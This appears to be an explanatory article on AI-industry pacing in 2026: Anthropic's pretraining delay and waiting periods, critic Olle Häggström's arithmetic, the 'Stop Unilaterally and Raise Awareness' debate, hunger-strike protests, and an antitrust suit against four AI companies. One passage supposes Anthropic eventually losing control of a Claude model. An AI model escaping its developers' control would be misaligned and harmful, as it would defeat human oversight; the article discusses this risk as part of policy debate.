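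In practice, Anthropic did more than before. It delayed pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, for its next model from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the delay had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. More than 100 employees moved from pretraining to alignment, security and related work, according to Wright. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

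Callender was fasting outside Anthropic when Amodei announced the delay, but the fast is unlikely to have caused it. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining in November and had already done a good deal of security work by the time of the announcement, so it probably decided to delay before Callender stopped eating on the 23rd.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was scathing about the difference. He supposed that Anthropic would train six more generations of Claude before losing control of one. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the disaster by 84 days.

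On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would add between 360 and 540 days, or about a year to a year and a half. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By this arithmetic, the wait he wants the law to require would add roughly that much time, while the wait he has adopted would add less than three months. Both figures overstate the delay, because a company can keep using its older models for research while it waits.

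Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. By late 2026 this position had a name, "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), and well-known writers on AI were debating it on its merits. Reichstadter had asked nearly the same of Anthropic, but hardly anyone had debated his demand that way while he was fasting. There is no evidence that SURA's supporters got the idea from him.

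The November essay is also Amodei's fullest attempt so far to give the justification Reichstadter had demanded. He described the "haunting question" of whether to work on AI at all. He rejected the idea that developing AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the danger depends on how people build the technology, and that a careful company can reduce it for everyone. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But Anthropic alone would decide whether that was so, and in February it had abandoned a similar formal rule. He also did not say why people who never agreed to the remaining risk should have to bear it.

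One passage in the essay gives some support to the idea that outsiders can influence a company. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He wrote that after a few recruits do this, other companies become "much more interested" in that practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, a protest could work by changing what prospective employees ask about in interviews, though no one has reported a recruit bringing up a hunger strike.

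### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They allege that public statements by the companies' leaders on 12 September formed an illegal agreement to slow down, and that slowing down would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs hope to represent paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini across the United States.

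Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors but generally leaves each company free to produce less. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, only to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

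On that view, Reichstadter made the legally safer demand, since Anthropic could have stopped alone without making or breaking any agreement. The conditional pause is riskier because, although an executive who says he would stop if his rivals did has not yet agreed on anything with them, if they say the same and then all stop, the exchange begins to look like an offer and an acceptance. The promise was meant to give each company confidence about what the others would do, which the members of a cartel also need.

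Good intentions may not excuse an agreement to suppress competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the Court rejected this justification.

The 2026 lawsuit looks weak on its facts. The four leaders endorsed a general direction without specifying a rate or date, and seventeen days later OpenAI announced a wide range of new products. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage answers like the one Hassabis gave Chang. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption before starting work on safety. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, so Amodei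 had little prospect of a waiver that autumn. In November he announced voluntary steps, each of which Anthropic could take without its rivals.
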